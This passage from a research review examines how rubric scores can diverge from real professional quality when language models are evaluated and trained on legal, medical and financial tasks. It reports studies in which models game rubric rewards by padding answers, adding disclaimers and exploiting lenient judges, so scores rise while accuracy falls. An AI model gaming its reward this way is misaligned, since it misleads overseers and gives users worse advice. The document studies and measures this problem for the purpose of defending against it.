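# Rubric design practices that narrow the gap between form and substance in professional evaluation

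## Professional rubrics and the gap between form and substance

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, against which a judge scores an answer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement, where rubrics turned a grader's unspoken sense of quality into written standards that other graders could apply. AI developers now use rubrics to score language models' legal, medical and financial work, and to train the models. An answer can meet every criterion and still be useless or even harmful to the person who asked for it. The form-substance gap is the difference between how well an answer scores on its rubric and how well it meets the professional standard the rubric is meant to represent.

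### Grading without an answer key

Most professional writing can't be graded with an answer key, as a multiple-choice test can. In *SoK*, a review of how people and machines grade legal writing, Nagl (2026) calls an answer open-text when the candidate applies law to facts in free prose and no key can list every acceptable version. Questions that require such answers often have more than one defensible solution. German examination law forbids examiners to mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons.

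Outcomes cannot serve as the missing answer key either. A strong brief may lose because the facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench*. A weak brief may also win because the law clearly favours its side.

That leaves expert opinion, which is less consistent than one might hope. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of .58, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the average of all 17 reached .96. A panel of that size gives a dependable grade but is too expensive for grading thousands of model outputs. In a German study, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 mock exams on an 18-point scale, and the highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by 6.47 points on average. Those graders all had the model solution but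 no scheme for converting it into points.

A rubric supplies that scheme. Experts decide in advance what a good answer contains and how much each part is worth, so anyone who disputes the result can see where points were lost. According to Nagl, rubrics raise agreement between human graders, especially when the criteria fit the task and the graders get training or sample answers. Even with a rubric, graders still differ in severity and interpret the same criterion differently.

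### Criteria, weights and judges

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) shows what such a rubric looks like in practice. For this benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks in law and finance, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, with 10 to 30 criteria per task. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, follows the same design with 48,562 criteria.

A criterion is a statement about the answer that a judge can mark true or false. It should cover only one thing and contain all the information the judge needs. One PRBench task concerns how a bank can keep its liquidity coverage ratio above the regulatory minimum during a market shock. One criterion in its rubric is that the answer defines the ratio as high-quality liquid assets divided by 30-day stressed net cash outflows.

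A criterion's weight is the number of points attached to it. PRBench uses whole numbers from -10 to 10, excluding zero. The liquidity formula has a weight of +10, in the band for content an answer must include to address the question. Optional refinements earn 1 to 3 points. A criterion with a negative weight is a penalty item, which subtracts points when an answer has the fault it describes, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

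The judge is the person or language model that decides whether an answer meets a criterion. The number of verdicts needed largely determines which is used. Scoring 20 models once on all of PRBench takes about 387,000 verdicts, far more than a team of lawyers and analysts could deliver each time a new model appears. Akyürek and colleagues therefore tested several language models as judges on 101 tasks, with two human experts marking the same criteria. They chose OpenAI's o4-mini, which agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Its score was 0.60, against 0.59 for the experts, on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that reaches 1 when two raters always agree. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal practice, chose its judge similarly. Three legal experts graded a sample of answers, and the model whose grades came closest to theirs became the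 judge.

The PRBench figures show that a machine can apply a criterion roughly as an expert would, and that experts often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Neither finding is evidence of whether a high total score means good work.

### The additive score

Once the judge has returned its verdicts, something has to combine them. The usual method, additive scoring, scores each criterion separately and sums the weighted results:

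score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and s is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The denominator is the number of points a perfect answer could earn. PRBench uses this formula, then averages over all tasks and sets any negative average to zero. *PLawBench* likewise divides an answer's total points by the maximum possible. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes the weighted sum as the default way to turn a judge's criterion scores into a single reward for training.

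The formula is easy to compute and explain. It also treats every criterion as independent, so two points for a minor courtesy count as much as two points for the decision that determines the outcome.

In an invented example, a client asks for advice about a claim that will be lost unless it is filed in court within nine days. Two answers are graded with a generic rubric, which applies the same five criteria to any question about bringing a claim. One answer is polished, well organised and covers all five criteria, but it tells the client that there is a year to file. The other is short and sound. It tells the client to file now, sets out what the client must prove and warns that the evidence is thin, but it leaves out remedies, which are what a court could order if the client wins.

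| Criterion (invented example) | Weight | Polished answer, wrong deadline | Short answer, right deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Mentions a limitation period (the time allowed for filing) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B. Names the elements of the claim | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C. Discusses remedies | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D. Notes weak evidence | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E. Recommends next steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 10 | 10/10 | 8/10 |

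Any practising lawyer would prefer the second answer, which is shorter but scores two points lower on the rubric. A client who follows the first answer loses the case before it starts, whereas the second leaves the client able to ask about remedies next week.

### Two sources of the gap

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a score can come out too high, which need different repairs. Either the judge credits a criterion that the answer did not meet, or the judge applies every criterion correctly but the rubric omits something that matters.

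To study judges' errors, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the judge used during training passed a criterion and three stronger models unanimously rejected it. The errors fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36% of cases the criterion had several parts and the judge settled for some of them. If the claim in the invented example has four elements and an answer names two, a judge that awards the three points for criterion B makes this mistake.
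- In 35% the judge treated something unstated as though it were on the page. An answer that advises the client to look for more documents has not said that the evidence is weak, but a lenient reader may infer it and award criterion D.
- In 29% the judge matched the topic and missed the precise point, as when it credits a discussion of remedies because the answer describes the client's losses.

The proportions barely changed between a weak judge and a strong one, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. This suggests that checking text against criteria is itself difficult, beyond the blind spots of any one model. However, the reference panel also consisted of language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule out errors that the panel shares with the judges under test.

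None of this explains the filing-deadline case, where every verdict on the polished answer is correct. Criterion A requires only that the answer mention a limitation period, which it does, and a flawless judge would also give it 10 out of 10. The fault is in the rubric, which has no criterion for whether the stated period is right.

Omissions of this kind are hard to catch because reviewing criteria one at a time does not reveal them. PRBench required each rubric to cover all aspects of a perfect answer and had a second expert review the work. In a later check, independent experts judged the individual criteria sound 93.9% of the time. That is a good result, but it covers only the criteria that were written, not any that were missing. Yang and colleagues trace the problem to a deeper cause, the assumption that quality divides cleanly into parts that someone can name beforehand. Experienced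 lawyers recognise strategic judgement or persuasive force when they read it, but may struggle to express either as a true-or-false statement.

Rubric authors write mostly presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Absence-based criteria require an answer to avoid something or to make a correct claim, so the judge has to check whether a statement is true rather than just look for its topic. All five criteria in the invented rubric are presence-based, as is most of the weight in the rubric collections that Mahmoud and colleagues examined. They explain persuasively that an expert can list what a good answer should contain. Listing every way an answer might be misleading, bloated, overconfident or subtly false is much harder, and the list would never be complete.

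A criterion that checks for the absence of an error does not need a negative weight. A rubric could instead award two points for "The filing deadline stated is correct," and a polished answer with the wrong deadline would not earn them.

### Scoring an answer and training on the score

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. How much this matters for a rubric depends on how people use the score.

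A benchmark scores finished answers. If the model that wrote them had no exposure to the rubric, the gap between form and substance is a measurement error. Some poor answers score well, largely by accident, so readers should trust the results a little less. Rubric-based training, by contrast, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored highest. In mathematics or programming, a checker can often confirm that the result is right. For questions with no single correct answer, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses the rubric score as the reward instead.

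The scale of the search makes this risky. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained models on medical questions, among others, drawing eight answers to each of 64 prompts at every step. A run lasted 300 steps and so produced roughly 150,000 scored answers. Training reinforces any habit that raises the score, whether or not it helps a patient.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also explains which habits an additive score encourages. Under such a score, the expected reward is a weighted sum of the probabilities that the model satisfies each criterion. Raising one of these probabilities increases the reward at a fixed rate, set by the criterion's share of the total weight, however difficult the criterion is. With equal weights, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care adds as much reward as a reminder to drink water. The reward therefore does not favour the decision,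 even though it takes clinical reasoning that the model may not reliably have, while the reminder takes almost no effort. This argument does not prove that every training run will produce such habits, but the paper gives a case that fits. Given the message "My baby has a fever," a model trained on an additive score produced an answer of 10,900 characters that failed both of the criteria physicians had written for the case, one of which was that the referral to a doctor should not be buried in verbose text.

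The invented rubric would create a similar incentive. Adding a stock paragraph on remedies to the short answer gains two points, while correcting "a year" to "nine days" in the polished answer takes legal research and gains nothing.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the gap between the training reward and a separate signal of quality, and finds that the exploitation sets in late in training. A developer who checks only early results may see real improvement and conclude that the rubric is safe to optimise further.

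### Practices for narrowing the gap

Rubric designers have several practices for keeping the score closer to the standard. Criteria can be written for the individual task, so that instead of "mentions a limitation period" the rubric requires the date by which this client has to file. Penalty items deduct points for a named error, such as telling the client that there is a year left. Gates and similar scoring rules void or cap the credit earned elsewhere when an answer fails a decisive condition, so that a good passage on remedies cannot make up for a missed deadline. Holistic judgement adds a single verdict on the whole answer, and expert override lets a professional replace the rubric's score. Anchor exemplars are real answers with agreed scores, which judges study to learn what each score means. Designers can also test a rubric with gamed answers, which meet its wording but fail the task,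 as the polished answer does here.

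## How the gap is measured

To tell whether any of these practices works, an evaluator needs a second assessment of the answers scored with the rubric. Researchers have used four: a stronger judge applying the same rubric, a judge that sees no rubric, expert criteria not used in training, and experts' preferences between answers. None of them measures the professional standard directly, and each detects only some kinds of scoring error.

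In the filing-deadline example, a stronger judge with the same rubric would still give the polished answer full marks. A judge with no rubric might mark the answer down, but only if it noticed the wrong deadline. A separate set of expert criteria would catch the error if one criterion stated the right date. A practising lawyer would choose the other answer, but no developer can pay lawyers to read every answer a model produces in training.

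### A stronger judge on the same rubric

When two judges score the same answer differently under the same rubric, at least one has misapplied the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues used this comparison to isolate judge error. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric from RubricHub, a machine-generated collection. In each field, one run used rewards from a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another used rewards from a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B), with all other training settings the same.

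The reference was a panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which graded answers for evaluation and never supplied the reward. On answers from the untrained model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and in most of its errors it passed criteria that the panel failed. In science, these errors made up 19.8% of its verdicts, and the reverse made up 4.4%.

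A rising reward during training mixes real improvement with credit that the judge gives by mistake. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and looked only at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of those criteria, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × J) ÷ Σ(w × N)

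Here, w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. The sums run over every criterion for 300 test prompts. If the judge newly credits three criteria worth 3, 2 and 2 points, and the whole panel rejects only the one worth 3, the rate is 3/7, or 43%.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The weak judge's scores climbed steeply over the same period, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. A larger student model made little difference. When students with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters were trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, the rate also started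 near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

These percentages describe only new credits, so a rate of 65% does not mean that most of the reward was false. A criterion that the judge credited, dropped and then credited again also counts as new, so an erratic judge raises the rate. The unanimity requirement makes the measure cautious, however, because one lenient panel model is enough to keep a credit from being counted as false.

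The three kinds of judge error described earlier came from these runs. The most common specific mistake, at 32.9% of all cases, was passing a criterion when the response met only one of its two requirements. Judges did this despite instructions to pass a criterion only if every part was met. Rubric authors can prevent some of these errors by splitting compound criteria. The mix of errors stayed much the same throughout training.

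Running three frontier models over every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a measure that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers then calculate how probable those answers are under the same model with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training judge's score always peaked at or near the end, so it could not be used to detect that a run had gone on too long. However, the measure tracks how well a model has absorbed the rubric, so it cannot detect what the rubric leaves out.

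### A judge shown no rubric

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three frontier models compare answers from before and after training in the medical run with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 of the 500 prompts. On 304 of those, the panel chose the trained model when it used the rubric and the untrained model when it didn't. The reverse happened on only eight.

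A better judge therefore does not close the gap by itself. The rubric-free ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, indicate what the training had changed:

| Quality dimension | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | -0.85 | -0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | -2.91 | -1.38 |
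| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | -1.10 | -0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | -0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | -1.02 | -0.24 |

Completeness was the only dimension that clearly improved, while answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. In medicine, overall quality fell more than twice as far under the weak judge as under the strong one, and in science it fell about five times as far.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for an explanation in what the rubrics reward. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what each asks the judge to check. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%; the rest was unclassified. Over training, the model's success on presence-based criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to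 60.4%. The rubric-free safety rating fell slightly over the same period, so the added warnings did not make the answers safer in the panel's view.

The 90.2% figure somewhat overstates how much of the rubric a model can satisfy by padding. Just under half of the total weight is on criteria that require a specific statement, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. An answer has to get that fact right to earn the points, but the criterion doesn't test any other claim in the answer.

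Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt across checkpoints and found that success on presence-based criteria correlated with longer answers (0.53) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were incorrect (-0.01). Individual claims had apparently not become less reliable, but the longer answers contained more of them, and so more errors for a patient to act on.

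The rubric-free judge's instructions were less neutral than the name suggests. The judge had to rate the five named dimensions before giving an overall score. The scale for factual correctness counts errors, with the lowest mark for five or more false claims, so a long answer tends to score lower than a short one with the same error rate. The judge was also told to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That instruction is sensible for medical advice, but it means the 78.4% partly reflects the priorities written into the prompt. Rubric-free verdicts are sensitive to such wording, and in science, judges from two model families have given sharply different verdicts without a rubric.

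The study has other limits, most of which Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. The link between presence-based criteria and worse answers is a correlation, and they did not retrain with a rebalanced rubric to test it. They ran each configuration with a single random seed, so they did not measure how much results vary by chance between training runs. Every weight in the training rubrics was positive, so the experiment does not show how much penalties would have helped. Finally, they used another group of language models as the reference for quality.

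### Expert criteria held out from training

Testing a model on criteria it never trained on can show whether it learned something beyond its own rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their medical runs on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, for which physicians had written the criteria. The untrained model scored 0.214. The model trained with the weak judge reached 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge ended at 0.316, close to its peak. The weak-judge model's decline supports the panel's finding that much of that judge's later reward was undeserved.

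*Rubric Dropout*, which proposes leaving a random part of the rubric out of the reward at each training step, combines held-out criteria with a second judge. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward for its training runs. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model costing at least 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to questions from outside the training set. The comparison yields two measures:

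- The proxy-gold gap is the training judge's score minus the stronger judge's score.
- The overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the training judge passes and the stronger judge rejects.

In an ordinary medical run with the full rubric and an 8-billion-parameter model, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points, and the overclaim fraction averaged 40.4% between steps 400 and 600. The stronger judge's score fell more steeply in science, dropping 22 points from its peak. The science test questions came from *ResearchQA* (2025), a benchmark of scholarly questions across 75 fields.

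*Rubric Dropout* bases its conclusion on the divergence between the two judges' curves rather than the size of the gap, because the stronger judge also makes mistakes. If a judge were always too strict by the same amount, its whole curve would be lower, but it would not fall while the other judge's curve rose. As the paper concedes, this does not rule out a judge whose errors change along with the answers. The answers do support the paper's interpretation, since by late in training they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

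Held-out criteria can have the same faults as the criteria used in training. HealthBench is better balanced than RubricHub, partly because it includes penalty items, but presence-based criteria still account for 76.1% of its weight. In the strong-judge run that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, HealthBench scores rose from 0.21 to 0.31, while answers to its questions grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. But the rubric-free judges rated the trained model's answers slightly worse overall than the untrained model's.

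### Experts' direct preferences

Professionals can judge which of two answers they prefer without a rubric or a model judge. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using rubrics that another language model had extracted from published papers. In a 225-hour study, machine-learning experts compared plans from before and after training and preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of research goals.

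That is a counterexample to the idea that rubric-based training makes answers worse. Two features of the training may have contributed. Goel and colleagues penalised any plan that exceeded a strict length limit, because plans had become much longer in early experiments. They also attached seven general guidelines to every criterion, including that the plan should have no overlooked flaws and that each part should be consistent with the whole. The judge could credit a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan violated none of these guidelines, so even presence-based criteria included a check for faults. The comparison with the medical results is loose because the field, the model and the judges all differed.

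Expert preferences have limits too. The experts read the plans but did not carry them out, so their choices are informed predictions about which plan would work. It is also hard to tell from a preference why one answer is better, or whether either is good enough to use.

*ResearchQA* suggests caution about discarding the rubric altogether. It tested how well model judges could predict experts' choices between pairs of answers. Judges that also used the rubric predicted those choices more accurately than judges simply asked which answer was better. Without criteria, a model may lack the specialist knowledge needed to tell two fluent answers apart. A rubric can therefore help judge answers that nobody optimised against it, even if it becomes a poor guide once a model has trained on it.

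### How far model judges stand in for professionals

Most of this evidence depends on language models acting as judges. The usual test is whether a model agrees with experts on each criterion as often as experts agree with one another. Researchers often report the result as macro-F1, which scores the judge's pass and fail verdicts separately, penalizing both wrong verdicts and missed ones, and averages the two scores. Perfect agreement gives 1. Both kinds of verdict count equally, so a judge cannot do well by passing everything.

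On HealthBench, GPT-4.1's published agreement with physicians is 0.709, which Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, describe as roughly the level of agreement among physicians. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, repeated the check on 3,000 physician-graded examples and found the model slightly ahead. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, reports the opposite order for English-language judges on 52 cases. On PRBench's legal and financial tasks, Akyürek and colleagues found almost no difference between o4-mini and a second expert.

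| Check | Model judge with experts (macro-F1) | Experts with one another (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| PRBench, o4-mini (Akyürek and colleagues) | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| HealthBench, 3,000 examples, GPT-4.1 (Agnoli and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| HealthBench, 52 cases, several judges (*JHealthBench-L*) | 0.67 | 0.73 |

On these figures, a good model judge is about as reliable as one additional professional. That is a modest standard in medicine, where physicians split on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed (a case is one criterion applied to one answer). Their disagreement limits how well any judge can match them. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case.

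Some of that disagreement is avoidable. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but on only 13.4% of cases with real medical uncertainty and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Supplying the missing facts in the question should therefore make verdicts more consistent, although this factor explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

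Disagreements over individual criteria add up in an answer's total score. When two physicians graded the same answers for *JHealthBench-L*, their scores differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where a perfect answer earns 1. A difference that large makes the score for any one answer unreliable, whether a physician or an equally accurate model graded it. Averaging over hundreds of answers removes much of the random error.

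Model judges show signs of a consistent bias, which averaging cannot remove. In *ResearchQA*, experts judged that an answer completely covered a rubric item 12.3% of the time, while GPT-4.1-mini did so 26.0% of the time. Adding more model judges may not help if they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels on all seven sets of material scored on graded scales. Agreement among three models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts.

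The same concern applies to the panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used. Its members reached macro-F1 scores between 0.79 and 0.81 when checked against medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The strong training judge scored 0.80 in both fields, so the panel was no closer to the experts than the judge it was supposed to check. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected under the strong judge may therefore be the panel's own errors. The findings about the weak judge are better supported, because its agreement with the experts was lower, at 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science, and its HealthBench scores later fell.

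The experts in that check graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained on the rubrics. Agreement on ordinary answers does not guarantee agreement on answers shaped by hundreds of training steps to score well with a judge. To test whether agreement holds, evaluators would need experts to grade a sample of answers from late in training, when the gap is likely to be widest.

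## Criteria written for the individual task

Criterion A in the filing-deadline example requires only a mention of a limitation period because it has to fit any question about bringing a claim. Only a criterion written for this client can include the date on which the client loses the right to sue.

### From a topic to a required answer

An expert who rewrites a generic criterion starts with the main decision in the case, which here is whether the client should file at once or gather more evidence first. The expert then identifies the fact that settles it, which is that only nine days remain. Criterion A becomes "States that the deadline is nine days away." Finally, the expert specifies which answers should get credit. A general warning about time limits should not, nor should an answer that gives nine days in one paragraph and a year in another. An answer that gives the correct calendar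 date should pass.

Under the new wording, the polished answer drops from 10 points to 8 and ties with the short answer, which stays at 8. The judge can now detect the wrong deadline, but criterion A is still worth only two of the ten points, so a mistake that loses the case lowers the score no more than leaving out remedies does.

Published rubrics follow the same method on harder material. In one PRBench task, a lawyer asks how to defend a New Hampshire client before trial. The police arrested the client for filming an officer from his own driveway, and he faces a wiretapping charge because the video has sound. A generic rubric might require that the answer "applies the law to the facts." The expert's rubric breaks that application into steps:

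- Eight points go to the rule that the statute protects speech only if the speaker reasonably believes that nobody will intercept it.
- Seven go to the inference that passers-by can often see and overhear what happens in a driveway.
- Eight go to the conclusion that this officer had no such belief.

An answer that recites the statute but never mentions the driveway earns eight of those 23 points.

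*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) reproduces a HealthBench rubric for a person in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit, who asks what to do if there are complications. Physicians gave seven points for advising the user to raise the hips if the umbilical cord slips out, and to avoid pushing it back in. They deducted ten for recommending manoeuvres that people in labour cannot perform on themselves, though a midwife might use them correctly.

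### How three benchmarks write and check their criteria

PRBench's contributors write questions only in their own specialty, drawing on their work or on what clients ask them. Where the law matters, they hint at the jurisdiction, which narrows the range of correct answers and so makes the rubric less subjective. The expert first assigns each criterion one of six severity levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then gives it a weight. A second expert edits the task and sends the author feedback, an automated check flags criteria that break the writing rules, and reviewers read a random sample. In the final check, independent experts had to give a short written reason for accepting or rejecting each criterion.

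Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation in HealthBench. The agreement checks described earlier test whether readers can apply those criteria consistently, but they don't test whether the criteria are the right ones.

*Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper way to produce criteria for each question, called DeCE (decomposed criteria-based evaluation), and applies it to a private set of US legal questions. Attorneys write each question and a gold answer, which separates the information a reply must contain from supporting authorities that merely help. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then turns the required information into criteria. For a question about medical malpractice suits in Minnesota, one criterion is that the answer identifies a second expert affidavit, due after 180 days.

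| Question set | Tasks | Criteria | Average per task | Who writes the criteria | Expert check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 | 48,562 | 9.7 | Physicians | Physicians grade sample answers against them |
| PRBench | 1,100 | 19,356 | 17.6 | Lawyers and finance professionals | A second expert edits; independent experts accept or reject |
| DeCE legal questions | 224 | 979 | 4.4 | A language model, from attorneys' gold answers | Experts review every criterion |

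The experts who reviewed DeCE's 979 criteria changed 11.95% of them, discarded 0.7% and added 2.0%. They accepted the whole set unchanged for 54.5% of the questions. Their changes tightened vague wording, separated statutes from case law and allowed for alternative precedents. These rates are low, but people who start from a draft may overlook what it omits, so the 2.0% could understate how much was missing.

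### Specific criteria against coarser ones

Dhole tested whether specific criteria help a judge recognise the better of two answers. For each HealthBench question, one answer came from a physician. The other came from a language model that had instructions to satisfy rubrics belonging to unrelated questions. Judges of several sizes from the Qwen family of models then scored both answers under four conditions:

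- no rubric at all
- five generic criteria, such as accuracy and completeness
- 37 criteria shared among many questions
- the physicians' criteria for that particular question

The judges preferred the physician's answer most often when they had the question's own criteria. They also preferred it more often with the 37 shared criteria than with no rubric. The shared criteria were coarser and produced many ties because both answers met them, just as both answers in the filing-deadline example mention a limitation period.

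The test was fairly easy for specific criteria, because an answer written to satisfy another question's rubric is likely to stray from the subject, and a judge can detect that with criteria tied to the right subject. A more serious problem is that the physician's answer was not always the better one. When Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, repeated the comparison on 105 HealthBench questions, the physician's answer scored higher on the physicians' own criteria only about 60% of the time. Dhole's ordering is plausible, but a judge's success rate in this test is a poor estimate of how well it recognises good medical advice.

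The DeCE study compared specific criteria with other methods in law. DeCE calculates two figures for each answer. Precision is the share of the answer's legal points and authorities that the gold answer supports. Recall is the share of the task-specific criteria that the answer meets. Yu and colleagues combined them in a score called F2, which gives recall more influence:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

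In the worked example, the gold answer supports four of the six points in the evaluated answer (0.67). The evaluated answer meets three of the four criteria (0.75), and its F2 score is 0.73.

Four US legal experts, each with at least ten years' experience, assessed five models' answers to 20 of the questions. DeCE's F2 scores correlated at 0.78 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.35 for a judge that gave a single overall mark from 0 to 4. Three existing methods that also measured precision and recall, but without criteria of this kind, reached between 0.38 and 0.48. Every method had the gold answer, so access to it does not explain DeCE's advantage.

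It may have come partly from how the experts marked the answers. They too assessed recall and precision, which Yu and colleagues combined into the F2 score used as the reference. The 0.78 therefore shows that a model can reproduce experts' item-by-item marking, but it is weaker evidence that the total matches an expert's overall view of whether a client could rely on the answer. Only one expert assessed each answer, so the study cannot show how closely two experts would have agreed.

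Gemini 2.5 Pro received the top overall mark for 71.3% of its answers, but separating the two figures revealed a weakness. Its typical answer met nearly all the criteria, yet the gold answer supported only about 42% of its points. The task-specific criteria measured coverage well but did not limit what else an answer could claim.

### Human-written against generated criteria

Because experts are expensive, developers increasingly ask language models to write the criteria. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much this reduces accuracy. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each task from the instruction, without seeing either answer, and a senior reviewer kept the criteria they agreed on. Judges then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they had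 written themselves, and with the human-written one. Both rubrics were specific to the task, so comparing them isolates the effect of who wrote them.

| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

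All seven judges tested were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human-written criteria than with their own. More computation did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with 32 sampled rubrics than with four. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with just two random human criteria.

In one task, a user asks what the savings on 120,000 will be over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic under whatever rate the answer assumes, so the judge using it chose an answer that made up a 3% rate over one that asked the user. Both rubrics were specific, but only the human one addressed the main problem in the task. The best of five methods for generating rubrics recovered 54% of the human criteria. For every method, more than half of the generated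 criteria matched no human criterion.

These tasks covered general conversation, coding, science, instruction-following and safety, so the figures may not carry over to law or medicine. Zhang and colleagues also selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. That helps explain why two of the judges in the table did worse than a coin toss without a rubric, and it probably makes rubrics look more valuable than they would on ordinary pairs. Human criteria did not remove every error. In one coding task, the judge identified that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required but still chose it for its better explanation.

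Generated rubrics can also contain scoring errors. Dhole asked Qwen3-14B, a small model, to write a rubric for the question about labour at a rural health post. Five of its ten criteria describe good behaviour but carry negative weights, such as minus five for an answer that "avoids suggesting any home management." The positive weights add up to 17 and the negative ones to minus 17, so an answer that did everything right would score zero.

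Examples written by experts help a model write better rubrics. When Dhole gave the same model the physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions, the correlation between scores from the model's rubrics and scores from the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55. The model's new rubrics were more specific but also more repetitive.

### Whether meeting generated criteria improves an answer

A developer who trains a model on generated criteria needs to know whether an answer gets better when it meets more of them. Skalnes and colleagues tested this directly by editing answers:

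1. GPT-5.6-Terra answered the 105 HealthBench questions.
2. Three models (Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus-5) each wrote a rubric for every question, working from the question alone.
3. A separate judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, marked the original answers against the physicians' criteria.
4. GPT-5.6-Terra edited each answer, changing as little as possible, so that it would pass every generated criterion.
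5. The judge marked the edited answers against the physicians' criteria again.

If the generated criteria captured what physicians wanted, the edited answers should have met more of the physicians' criteria too. The measure of success, which Skalnes and colleagues call interventional transfer, is the net gain as a share of the possible gain:

transfer = (expert criteria met after editing − expert criteria met before) ÷ expert criteria failed before

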